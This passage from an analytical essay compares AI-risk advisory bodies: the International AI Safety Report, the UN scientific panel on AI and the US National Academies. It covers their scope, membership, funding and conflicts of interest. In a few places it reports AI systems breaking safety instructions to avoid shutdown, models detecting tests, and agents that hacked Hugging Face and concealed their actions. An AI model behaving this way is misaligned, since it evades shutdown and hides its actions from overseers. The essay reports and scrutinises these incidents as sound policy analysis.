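He then reversed the policy, on the grounds that companies had driven most of the recent advances and did some of the research on risk that the report cited. In 2025, 14 companies reviewed the draft, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, along with 19 civil society groups. By 2026 the reviewers included 18 companies, now including OpenAI, and about 30 civil society groups.

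Outside specialists read early drafts of the 2026 edition. A consolidated draft then went to the panel, the senior advisers, and the company and civil society reviewers, and the writers used the feedback they thought appropriate. Meta therefore commented at the same stage as Brazil's nominee, and neither could insist on a change. Companies had more leverage over the EU's code of practice because the Commission needed them to sign it, while Bengio's team needs only information from them.

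Each country that Britain invited to the Bletchley summit could nominate one member of the panel, as could the EU, the UN and later the OECD. On the July 2025 list, about half of the national nominees worked for their governments, as science advisers, ministry officials or, in the American case, a government lawyer. Most of the others were academics or ran research institutes. Members are also responsible for promoting the findings in their own countries, according to the panel's page for the *International AI Safety Report*. This helps the report but is an unusual task for reviewers.

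### How the report records disagreement

The interim version has a section called "Differing views", which contains only the views of Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee. He objected to the negative tone and worried that readers might think the outlook was bleak whatever they did, which would weaken the report's effect on policymakers. He also wanted later editions to cover education, democracy, the range of possible regulation and human rights assessments, whose absence he called "a significant omission".

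Neither later edition has such a section. The redrafting may have satisfied everyone, or members may have seen little point in objecting to a text they could not change.

The *International AI Safety Report* mostly deals with disagreement by describing it. On whether people could lose control of AI within the next several years, it says that some experts find this implausible, some find it likely, and some think it has a modest chance but deserves attention because it would be so severe. The summary doesn't say how many experts hold each view, and readers learn more from the IPCC's standard phrases for likelihood. The 2026 report moved some way in that direction by including forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration.

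Bengio, who chaired the report, has warned since ChatGPT's launch that AI could pose an existential threat. He had the final say over the report but did not make this its conclusion, and it presents people who share his concern as one camp among several. A chair with strong views has more room to influence which subjects a report covers than what it concludes.

### What the scope leaves out

Every edition covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. The report makes no policy recommendations and does not cover other types of AI or the benefits of general-purpose AI, which the 2025 edition calls "vast" but beyond its scope.

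Because of these limits, a minister who reads only this report will learn a great deal about cyberattacks and little about what a country loses by adopting AI slowly, which was the French commission's main worry. The 2025 report also leaves out how regulation might affect the speed of AI development. Its chapter on remedies deals mainly with techniques that developers can use, such as training models to be more trustworthy and monitoring them afterwards, so a minister choosing between laws would need other sources.

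The International AI Safety Report has not always stayed neutral on policy. Its interim version ends by arguing that the precautionary principle makes it urgent for governments to seek agreement and fund work on the risks. This is a recommendation, though a mild one that few governments would object to. The later editions describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people unprotected. This is a fair account of the problem, but it steers readers towards asking when to act more than whether to act.

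### From thirteen risks to eight

| | May 2024 (interim) | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing experts | 75 | 96 | over 100 |
| Sections on particular risks | 13 | 13 | 8 |
| Longest of these | loss of control, jobs | environment | loss of control |
| Title of the chapter on remedies | Technical approaches to mitigate risks | Technical approaches to risk management | Risk management |
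| Companies reviewing the draft | none | 14 | 18 |
| US government nominee | yes | yes | no |

All three editions sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and all three start with harm from fake content, such as fraud and fake sexual images. In the first two, the other malicious uses were manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks and weapons. The malfunctions were unreliable products, bias and loss of control, and the systemic risks concerned jobs, the gap between countries in AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright.

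After the interim version, Bengio said the environment and the divide between countries deserved more space. The 2025 report gave both more, including eleven pages on the environment, one more than on loss of control. The 2026 edition dropped both sections, along with those on bias, market concentration, privacy and copyright, and added one on human autonomy, which covers overreliance on AI and the effects of companion apps. Because this edition came out for the Delhi summit, India's technology minister wrote one of its forewords. He called for fair access to computing power and data, a subject that no longer had its own section.

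The four risks in the EU's code of practice are all among the eight that remain. The 2026 list of key developments gives much of its space to biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that can detect when they are being tested. The 2025 key findings put established harms, including bias and privacy violations, ahead of these newer dangers.

The remedies changed in the opposite direction. The interim version had a section on techniques for making models fairer, and the 2025 edition had one on technical methods for privacy. The 2026 edition dropped "technical" from the title of its chapter on managing risks and gave more room to institutions. It discusses the safety frameworks that twelve companies published or updated in 2025, and ways for society to absorb harm that safeguards fail to stop, such as stronger critical infrastructure. It also moved open models into this chapter from the one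 on risks.

Bengio and colleagues give several reasons for the narrower focus on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They say evidence is thinnest there, so careful analysis is most useful. The Bletchley Declaration had also singled out the frontier, and the UN's new scientific panel could cover the broader subjects. They also mention "extensive consultation" but do not say whom they consulted.

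The focus on emerging risks does not explain every choice of topic. The International AI Safety Report describes robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media, which makes that risk hardly more emerging than bias, yet AI-generated media kept its section. Companion apps do not need a frontier model either. The new scope looks like a compromise between focusing on emerging risks and a judgement about which subjects other bodies would cover.

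The prospect of a UN report explains the change better than the British government's decision to take bias out of the AI Security Institute's work, though nobody has published the planning documents that could confirm it. Peter Kyle announced that decision in February 2025, the month planning for the 2026 edition began, and the institute houses the secretariat. The timing is suggestive, but Pouget and colleagues had proposed a narrow report alongside a broad UN one six months earlier. The writers also cut the environment and copyright, which Kyle had not mentioned, and added companion apps.

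### Critics of the narrow scope

In the Carnegie analysis, published three months after the interim version, Pouget and colleagues praised that version as the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of the risks, but they also listed its limits. It covered only general-purpose AI, leaving out recommendation algorithms and facial recognition, which already have large effects. It addressed only risks, though many governments care as much about benefits. Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich. The process had no way to include secret or company data, or to consider the public's views.

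The critics were friendly, and some of them were close to the project. Claire Dennis, one of the two lead authors, is on the secretariat's list for the 2025 edition. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI has been one of the report's writers since the start, and Scott Singer of Carnegie became one in 2026. They knew how the process worked, but had less reason than an outsider to question whether it should exist.

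They mainly argued that no single report could fix all these problems. A narrow one could seem to treat advanced AI as the most important issue, which could put off poorer countries as well as China and France, which want strong AI industries of their own. A broad one would be slow and give governments more to disagree about, and Britain and the US might feel that it drew attention away from the risks. They therefore recommended both a broad report from the UN, with governments closely involved, and a quick annual report on advanced AI, led by independent scientists.

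Bengio's team has since adopted the narrow half of that plan, but not the reforms meant to accompany it. Pouget and colleagues wanted more countries, a wider range of sources and a permanent home, perhaps with the network of national safety institutes, the OECD or the International Science Council. The panel has added the OECD and lost the US. Britain still hosts the secretariat and has promised to provide it until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home.

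A week after the full report came out, Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology criticised it in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). Dobbe works in system safety, a branch of engineering that treats accidents as failures of a whole system, including its operators, managers and rules. Engineers can make a model more reliable, but in his view they cannot make it safe on its own, because safety depends on how and where people use it. For example, a model that sometimes gives wrong medical answers is much more dangerous in a clinic where nobody checks them.

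Dobbe also complained that the writers had listed risks without asking whether the list was complete or explaining how they had chosen it. This is a good criticism of a report whose chair decides the scope. The 2026 edition answers half of it, since the writers now give a criterion but say little about how they settled on it. The edition does more to address his criticism of the technical framing. Its chapter on remedies gives more weight to institutions, Dobbe was one of its informal reviewers, and Shalaleh Rismani, with whom he had written a paper on finding hazards in AI systems, became one of its core writers.

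### Sceptics among the contributors

Bengio picked contributors with differing views on AI risk. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, has been a senior adviser on all three editions, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor joined the writing group in 2025 and stayed on. The two argue that AI is a "normal technology" that will change society over decades, as electricity did, and they are well-known critics of predictions of AI catastrophe. Gaël Varoquaux, who sat on the French commission, and Alondra Nelson, who led the Biden White House's work on a set of civil rights principles for AI, have also advised on every edition. Bommasani, who thinks the summits are too political to lead scientific consensus, has written for all three.

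Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who fear that people could lose control of AI, are also senior advisers. An adviser in either camp can object to a draft but cannot veto it, and the report does not necessarily represent any contributor's views. So Narayanan may not agree with the pages on loss of control, but he probably wouldn't have stayed through three editions if he thought the process was a sham.

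The writing group has changed more than the advisers. Emma Strubell, known for research on AI's energy use, wrote for the 2025 edition but not the next. Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems for bias and other failures, and Shayne Longpre, who works on the data behind AI models, also left after 2025. The 2026 newcomers included Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, and Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research. The cut in scope probably explains most of this, since an edition without sections on the environment or copyright needs fewer people who study them. Even so, the change means that the 2026 writers know more about frontier AI than about harms from ordinary AI products, and those who plan the next edition will probably ask them what it should cover.

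### Why the United States is missing

Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce held the US seat on the panel for the first two editions. In February 2025 Vice-President Vance told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI race. Axios (2025) recalled the remark when it reported on Washington's distance from international talks on AI safety. But the US did not leave the panel then, and the July 2025 list includes a new American nominee, Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Department of Commerce.

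Neither the United States nor its previous panel member is listed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. According to the abstract, 29 nations nominated panel members, one fewer than the year before. TIME reported on the day of publication that the Trump administration had declined to sign off on the report. Bengio confirmed this and said the US had given feedback on earlier versions. The Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment.

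So the US refused to back the text, rather than losing its seat or forgetting to fill it. The administration has not said why. It may have disliked the content, or it may have been withdrawing from international commitments in general, as it had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. The second explanation seems more likely, because the report endorses no policy and had already dropped bias and the environment, two subjects this administration was especially likely to object to. But the report does warn about risks from products that American companies sell, and an administration that wanted to talk about opportunity might have objected to that alone.

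The US refusal probably had little effect on the text. Writers and advisers from Stanford, Harvard, Princeton and other American universities contributed, as did reviewers from Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under the IPCC's rules, the US could have held up the summary over a single sentence, but Bengio's rules gave it no vote, so he could publish without its approval. Having no vote also meant the US had little to lose by leaving. The US has more influence over the leading AI companies than any other government, and it no longer has a nominee whose job is to promote the findings at home.

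## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

The 2026 International AI Safety Report stopped covering the environment, privacy, bias and market concentration, partly because a new UN panel could cover such subjects. The panel's first assessment, published five months later, covered all four, and its next publication was a brief on loss of control.

In 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened a temporary advisory body on AI, which finished its work the next year by proposing a permanent scientific panel and a regular global dialogue on AI governance. Governments committed to both in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. The General Assembly created them by consensus in a single resolution on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel.

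The resolution asks the panel's members to present an annual report at the dialogue on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They can also publish short "thematic briefs" on subjects of their choice. Their work must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and it must not cover military matters. The panel therefore doesn't discuss autonomous weapons, and it treats chemical and biological attacks as outside its remit when the military is involved. This is an unusually clear case of a mandate shaping advice, because governments, some of which are developing such weapons, excluded them before anyone had applied to join the panel.

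### Forty members from 37 countries

The UN took applications for just over five weeks in the autumn of 2025 and received more than 2,600 from over 140 countries. Guterres then recommended 40 people to the General Assembly. He had to weigh expertise, discipline, region and gender, and give "due consideration" to government nominees. No more than two members could share a nationality. He chose 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries, including two each from the United States, China and Germany.

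Governments had argued about how much say they should have in the panel. Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations analysis, had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations. He writes that the bloc wanted governments to be more involved in choosing experts and to have a loose channel for guiding the panel afterwards, while richer countries strongly opposed any such channel. Guterres drew up the list of candidates, and the Assembly appointed them for three years.

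The General Assembly created the panel by consensus, but six months later, in February 2026, it appointed the members by a vote after the United States objected. Guterres said the panel would let all countries engage "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity (Euronews, 2026). The Trump administration also left the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel in February, but it had no seat on the UN panel because members serve as individuals. The UN panel's two American members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are university computer scientists.

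The limit on nationality does not restrict how many members can work in one country. According to the biographies on the United Nations' *Panel Members* page, six members listed under other countries hold posts at universities in the United States. Hoda Heidari, for example, is listed under Iran and works at Carnegie Mellon, and Adji Bousso Dieng is listed under Senegal and works at Princeton. Other members work in the regions they represent, such as Joyce Nakatumba Nabende at Makerere University in Uganda and Vukosi Marivate at the University of Pretoria.

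At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report. Ressa is a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021 and campaigns against disinformation.

### Staff and money

Oweke says that governments wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical help, because its agencies compete for money and for mandates on AI. The governments were unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred a working group that draws on many agencies. But the head of that office, Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinates the secretariat, and his staff handle its fundraising and communications.

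Other parts of the UN, including UNESCO and the human rights office, supplied the nine rapporteurs for the first report. Three people from the UN's university helped draft and edit the report. They answered to the panel on content and to the university on administrative matters, an arrangement meant to protect the panel's independence. The UN says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that nobody at the UN reviews or approves the findings.

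The panel relies on donors. In its first report, it thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy that eBay's founder set up. It says it could not have carried out its responsibilities without them.

### How it differs from the climate panel

Governments have a much larger role in the IPCC than in the UN's AI panel.

| | IPCC | UN scientific panel on AI |
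|---|---|---|
| Who decides the rules of procedure | All member governments | The panel's own co-chairs and vice-chairs |
| Who frames the questions | Governments help to define them | The panel, within the resolution |
| Who approves the summary | Governments, line by line | The panel |
| Time to produce a report | Several years | About three months for the first |
| Members' interests | Confidential forms, which a standing committee reviews | Members must disclose them, but the forms are not public |

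The resolution does not specify the AI panel's procedures because, according to Oweke, governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. Bengio, Ressa and up to three vice-chairs therefore had to both write and apply the rules.

In May 2025, while diplomats were still negotiating, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a way to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. Expert working groups would report twice a year, and a separate advisory council would have the chance to review the annual report. The resolution did not create such a council.

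The panel needs no government's approval, so it can work fast enough for AI, which changes a great deal during one IPCC cycle. But a government finds it harder to disown a text after spending a week arguing over it and then accepting it, and nobody outside the panel has a comparable stake in this report. Speed also limited the checking. The members wrote the first report over one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online, and they describe it as a basis for wider consultation with outside experts, which had not yet happened.

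The panel says it will take the outcomes of the global dialogue into account and is ready to accept new tasks from member states, which gives governments one way to influence its work. It is unknown how the panel would respond if a powerful government asked it to study an awkward subject or to leave a subject alone.

### The July report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the first global dialogue opened in Geneva. It covers seven domains:

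1. the science of AI and where it may go next
2. uses in science, health, education and agriculture
3. the economy
4. security, systems and the environment
5. human rights, information and democracy
6. culture, personal autonomy and child safety
7. management, governance and reliability

The resolution asked for opportunities as well as risks, so the panel gives substantial space to benefits, which the International AI Safety Report leaves out. It generally finds that narrow tools work well where people and institutions are ready for them. AI has helped to screen over 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and it prevented blindness because a network of clinics could treat the people it identified. In an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved performance in maths practice by 48%, and a tutor that gave only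 guided hints improved it by 127%. On a later test, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than expected, a problem the tutor largely avoided.

The summary starts its discussion of risks with harms that are already happening. These include sexual images of children and women made with AI, chatbots that flatter and agree with users in a mental health crisis, large-scale persuasion, and cyberattacks. According to the body of the report, an estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes. The body also gives an example of machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

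The panel then considers possible catastrophes. Novices might use AI for attacks that once needed expertise, and people lack reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The last group of risks comes from concentration. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. The panel thinks this concentration could help authoritarians or weaken democratic control.

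Under the resolution, members must also document scientific disagreement, but they do so unevenly. On the economy, they cite both an American study, which found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations had fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, and a Danish one, which found almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. On loss of control, they say that the risk "grows significantly" as systems gain autonomy, but they do not describe the disagreement among experts that the International AI Safety Report records. They also leave loss of control out of their examples of questions on which they cannot yet draw confident conclusions, though they include biological attack by private groups. According to the disclaimer, there is "broad consensus" but no member need endorse every point. The members published no dissents, so an outsider cannot tell whether the forty agreed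 on the loss-of-control findings or merely tolerated them.

### What the panel says about governance

The panel counts more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to company pledges. It finds them fragmented and concentrated at the company level, and says few include any measure of whether they work. It borrows the "evidence dilemma" from the International AI Safety Report, and favours a mix of binding law and softer measures such as technical standards.

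These conclusions are mild, but the members are sometimes prescriptive. They write that AI agents are a change that "demands action", that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, and that banning all children from generative AI would conflict with its benefits in education and health. Few readers would object, and it would be hard to write usefully about governance without such statements. But a ban for minors is under consideration in several countries, and the panel has taken a position against one version of it.

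The convenor's influence is clearest in what the panel says about institutions. The panel assumes that the UN is the leading global forum for risks that cross borders on this scale. It lists the AI summits and other venues, finds them partial and ad hoc, and calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between governments, companies and scientists. It adds that the Global Fund on AI, which Guterres had proposed, may help poorer countries. These judgments may be right, but a group convened by the OECD or the British government would probably have looked first to a different institution, and nobody on the panel's staff had a reason to question the choice.

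Although the assessment was non-prescriptive, Guterres, who had picked the panel's members, used its launch to urge governments to act, telling them "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the panel dwells on the failings of untested frameworks and neglects those already in force, such as the EU's AI Act and China's rules on generative AI. They think this could encourage governments to act by decree, and cite an American export-control order of June 2026 that forced Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide for 18 days. The criticism fits the governance chapter better than the report as a whole, because elsewhere the members write that most of the instruments needed "already exist" and that the open question is how to apply them. Forty people wrote the report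 in three months without much outside review, so it could easily contain both judgements.

### The September brief

In July the panel named the environment, child safety and governance instruments as likely subjects for its briefs, while leaving room for others. Its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, released on 21 September, instead covered the hacking of Hugging Face that summer by AI agents that OpenAI was testing.

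The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the press release for the brief, says researchers had long warned that loss of control needs three conditions: an AI system with a goal its makers did not intend, the capability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it to. According to Bengio, the Hugging Face incident brought all three together in a real system, and people had also observed AI with unintended goals in other cases. The immediate lesson the panel draws is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The lesson it considers graver is that companies' current training methods can produce agents that pursue their own goals, break safety rules on purpose and hide what they have done. If so, safeguards that work today may fail once agents understand them well enough to plan around them.

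The members do not predict a severe loss of control, but they say uncertainty about it is no reason to assume that people will stay in control. They point to incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity as partial models for a solution.

The incident explains the choice of subject better than Bengio's position as co-chair does, though he has warned about this danger for years. The EU's scientific panel, which the European Commission chose under much stricter rules, held a special meeting on the same events less than three weeks later. Space and quantum computing were also on the UN panel's list of possible topics, but the panel would have looked out of touch if it had published a brief on either that September.

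The panel's framing of the incident is more open to argument. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) objects that the brief treats a failure of company oversight mainly as a failure of the model. It argues that this turns corporate misconduct into a technical mystery that needs a computational fix, and sidelines ordinary liability law. The press release partly meets this objection, since its first lesson is about neglected security and one of its three conditions is the environment that people built around the agents. But it spends more words on what the agents did than on what OpenAI failed to do, and it never uses the word "liability". If poor security caused the incident, regulators can penalise the company and expect the next test to go better. But if training itself produces agents that hide their actions, a company that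 follows every rule could still have the same accident. The evidence of concealment gives the panel good reason to take the second possibility seriously, though that does not excuse the company.

*UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two days after the release, Bengio spoke to the Council and called for governments to license frontier AI. The duty not to prescribe policy covers the panel's publications, and he is free to hold his own views. But diplomats who had just received the brief could understandably have taken his proposal as the panel's conclusion.

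### Whose priorities?

Tucker and colleagues also say that the July report emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk, covers the harms of existing systems in less depth, and so mirrors the research of some of the panel's most prominent members. They object that the panel never explains how it chose and ranked its topics, but they do not question anyone's integrity.

The claim about thin treatment is not convincing. Of the eight findings in the report's central chapter, two are mainly about AI advancing faster than people's ability to test or control it. The other six cover the concentration of power, unequal access, the conditions for useful AI, disinformation and human rights. The critics' case on frontier AI is stronger, since the panel says general-purpose models are its main topic, and the central warning on the report's official web page is that safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities.

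The critics are right that the report reflects its members' research, but Bengio's is only part of it. The figures on how few languages AI serves come from a paper that Anna Korhonen, a member, co-wrote. A page on why fluent text is easier to produce than true text adapts an article by another member, Bernhard Schölkopf. Children's rights, Sonia Livingstone's speciality, come up in two chapters, and the integrity of information, Ressa's lifelong subject, has its own finding. The panel's make-up therefore probably did shape its priorities, pushing them towards breadth, as one would expect from a convenor that had to satisfy five regions and many disciplines. The critics' remedy, a published account of how members select topics, would be useful either way.

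Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, as the article discloses. In 2019 she was also among the members of the European Commission's expert group who thought its section on long-term risks excessive. Her view of how much space such risks deserve has been fairly steady, and so has Bengio's, though that does not make either of them wrong.

The panel warns that AI companies design most of the tests of their own models, yet it relies heavily on company sources. For example, its account of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model draws largely on Anthropic's own publications. Tucker and colleagues also want the panel to say how it corrects for this reliance. Correcting for it is hard because few others had access to the model. IARC, the cancer agency, dealt with a similar problem by admitting only public studies, but most public studies of frontier AI also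 come from the companies.

### Donors and employers

The critics describe the panel's funding accurately. The panel names its four donors but does not give amounts, separate cash from in-kind help, or publish any conditions. Tucker and colleagues write that this is "not evidence of capture", but they find it awkward for a body that warns about the concentration of AI in rich countries to depend on three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth. They recommend that donors pay into a common pool, so that no country's money supports a particular product, and that the UN separate the panel's scientific work from a secretariat whose host office has its own policy aims.

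The panel's members are "experts on mission", which means that each has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. But a government that funds a panel rarely needs to give instructions, because it can influence the panel by deciding whether to pay again next year. Until the UN publishes how much each donor gives, outsiders cannot judge whether losing one would matter.

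Oweke objects that four of the forty members hold their main jobs at large US technology firms. Because some of these firms have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff, he doubts that the panel can stay free of industry influence. Judging by the UN's list, he appears to mean Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce. Barral had also sat on the French commission. The EU's rule against employees of AI providers would have excluded all four.

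In their defence, the four company employees make up a much smaller share of the forty-member panel than companies had on the French commission or the EU's 2018 group, and the panel's authority does not depend on keeping them. They also know things about current systems that professors may not. The July report is critical of their employers, saying that assurance about safety "largely depends on developer goodwill" and criticising systems built to maximise engagement. Executives also have a separate outlet in the UN system. Common Dreams reported that in the same week the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that also supplies staff to the panel's secretariat, was launching a commission whose members included the head of Amazon. The commission's co-chair is the chief executive of Salesforce, where Savarese is chief scientist.

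Oweke's count also leaves out people with ties elsewhere. Andrei Neznamov chairs Russia's AI ethics commission and is a managing director at Sberbank, the country's largest bank, which the state controls. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy for the Japanese government, one of the donors. Two small details in the July report may come from such ties. The panel's list of regional open models includes Sberbank's GigaChat, citing the company's own blog, and its list of venues for international discussion includes Sberbank's AI Journey conference alongside the global AI summits. Nobody has shown who suggested either, and neither affects a conclusion. But few readers would recognise the names, and a note of members' interests beside the text would have helped.

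### A definition without people in it

Salvaggio's *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026) criticizes the panel's definition of AI and compares it with earlier official ones. In 2019 the OECD defined AI as a machine-based system that pursues "human-defined objectives" and is "designed to operate" with some autonomy. A 2023 revision dropped both phrases, and the EU's AI Act restored "designed to operate". The UN panel describes "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither designers nor objectives.

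Salvaggio thinks this wording makes AI look like a living thing that arrived by itself, which hides the people who should answer for it. He traces the wording to Bengio's concern with systems that act in ways their designers did not expect, and argues that such warnings help the industry by advertising how powerful its products are.

Salvaggio's own history contradicts part of his argument. The term "human-defined" had been dropped by 2023, before the UN panel existed, so Bengio's influence on the panel cannot explain the most important deletion. Leaving the term out is also reasonable if, as the September brief argues, training can give an agent goals that nobody chose. A definition limited to human-defined objectives would then fail to cover the systems that most need attention. The panel does hold designers responsible elsewhere, in a finding Salvaggio quotes that "design and deployment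 decisions" are the primary drivers of harm.

Still, he has a point about the wording. The panel could have added in half a sentence that people design and train these systems, which is just as true of agents with unexpected goals. The effect on law is probably small for now, because the EU has its own definition, but a country drafting its first AI law might well copy the UN's.

### What members must disclose

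On 25 September, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it assesses. The headline names OpenAI and Anthropic and attributes the word "conflicts" to the UN. That word could cover anything from a broken rule to an ordinary statement that members have interests and declare them, so it is weak evidence of wrongdoing.

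Ties of this kind are easy to find. Open Philanthropy, for example, has funded both OpenAI and Mila, the institute Bengio founded. Such a grant does not make the recipient favor OpenAI, and in September Bengio's panel sharply criticized how the company's agents had behaved. The more plausible worry, which also came up over the British taskforce, is that a few funders influence which experts are available to a convenor.

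The UN requires members to disclose every financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, but it does not publish the disclosures. It publishes members' names, nationalities and short biographies, and the biographies of Haitao Song and Carlos Coello Coello do not mention a current employer. There is no public account of who reviews the disclosures or whether a member has ever stepped aside from a topic.

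Tucker and colleagues describe several models from other bodies. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's form in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps its forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The AI panel also keeps its forms confidential but has not announced a committee to review them. The co-chairs could probably change this themselves before the next annual report, due in May 2027, since the resolution left the rules of procedure to them.

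## The US National Academies and RAND on AI and biological weapons

The UN panel wrote its own rules during its first months, but Congress has put into law some of the rules of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which have advised the American government since 1863. RAND, which does most of its research for US government departments, goes through far fewer formal steps before publishing an answer. Both the Academies and RAND have advised on whether AI makes a biological attack easier to carry out, as have a commission that Congress created and the International AI Safety Report.

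### How an Academies study works

The Academies' elected members give the institution its prestige, but a separate committee writes each report. Of the twelve people who wrote the 2025 report on AI and biology, the roster marks only one as a member of an academy. The National Academy of Engineering, one of the three academies, describes the process in roughly this order:

1. Staff and board members agree on a written question, the "statement of task", with the sponsor who is paying. The Academies' governing board must approve it, and occasionally turns a study down.
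2. The Academies appoint committee members, who serve as individuals and do not represent an employer or interest group.
3. The committee gathers evidence mostly in public and then deliberates in private.
4. Outside experts review the draft. The committee must answer their comments but need not accept them, and independent monitors judge whether the answers are good enough.
5. Every member signs off on the final text. The sponsor then receives it, with no opportunity to suggest changes.

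The U.S. Code's *Requirements relating to National Academy of Sciences* bars federal agencies from using advice from an Academy committee that any agency managed or controlled. The Academy must publish the names of the people it appoints and let the public comment. It must also make its "best efforts" to balance the committee fairly and to keep out anyone with a relevant conflict of interest. If it decides that a conflict is unavoidable, it can appoint the person anyway and disclose the conflict. The Academy itself judges what counts as balanced or unavoidable, so the law leaves the convening institution considerable discretion.

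The sponsor of a National Academies study helps write its statement of task but has no say over its conclusions. The National Academies tell reviewers to check that a report covers the whole statement of task and goes no further. Recommendations have to name specific actors and ask only for things within their power. According to the National Academies' *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work*, the institution avoids sponsors who look like advocates and projects that would require value judgements. A study of whether governments should slow AI down would therefore be hard to start, whereas a study of what a particular kind of AI can do fits the rules well.

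Requiring every member to agree also favours caution. Richard Shiffrin, a psychologist who helped lead an Academies colloquium on trust in science, said in 2017 that scientists' most common complaint about these committees was "that they're too careful".

### Six members with undisclosed interests

The rules on conflicts of interest have failed before. The Academies' May 2016 report on genetically engineered crops stated that the committee "did not identify any conflicts of interest among its members". Krimsky and Schwab (2017), in *Conflicts of interest among committee members*, checked the 20 members against patent records, CVs, news articles and the disclosures in their journal papers. They found that six had financial ties to the industry that gave them a reason to favour the technology. Five had received research money from companies with a stake in the crops, and five held or had applied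 for relevant patents.

Those six people were the committee's only experts in plant biotechnology, molecular biology, plant breeding, weed science and food science, so they may have written whole chapters. The Academies had industry ties too. Monsanto, DuPont and Dow had each given them up to $5 million, and a Monsanto representative sat on a board that oversaw the study.

The National Academies (2017) replied the next day. They called it "unfair and disingenuous" to apply an outside definition of conflict in place of their own policy, with which every member had complied. Their objection has some merit, because Krimsky and Schwab counted ties from the previous three years and investments of any size, while the Academies asked only about current interests and ignored investments under $10,000. Schwab also worked for Food & Water Watch, an advocacy group. But the difference in definitions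 excuses only one of the six members, because the other five had patents or industry money while they served. The study examined the members and not their reasoning, so it cannot show whether these interests changed the report's conclusions.

Within two months, Basken (2017) reported in *Under fire, National Academies toughen conflict-of-interest policies* that the Academies would review the policy and start naming conflicts in their reports. The Scientist's *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy* adds that staff would have to follow the same rules as committee members. The Academies told Basken that they had used about 5,500 experts in 2016 and found a relevant conflict in 14 of them. That is about one in 400, while Krimsky and Schwab had found six in a committee of 20. Crop genetics probably has closer ties to industry than most subjects the Academies study, but a gap that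 large also suggests that they had been looking for conflicts very narrowly.

In 2021 the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a Washington watchdog, sent the Academies 11 recommendations for a stronger policy. POGO (2021) wrote that the Academies' credibility was "on shaky ground" because they still failed to disclose members' potential conflicts of interest.

### The Defense Department's question

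In Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, President Biden directed the National Academies to study AI and biological risk. The Defense Department paid for most of the work. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the committee and staff thank the department for its "guidance in forming the scope".

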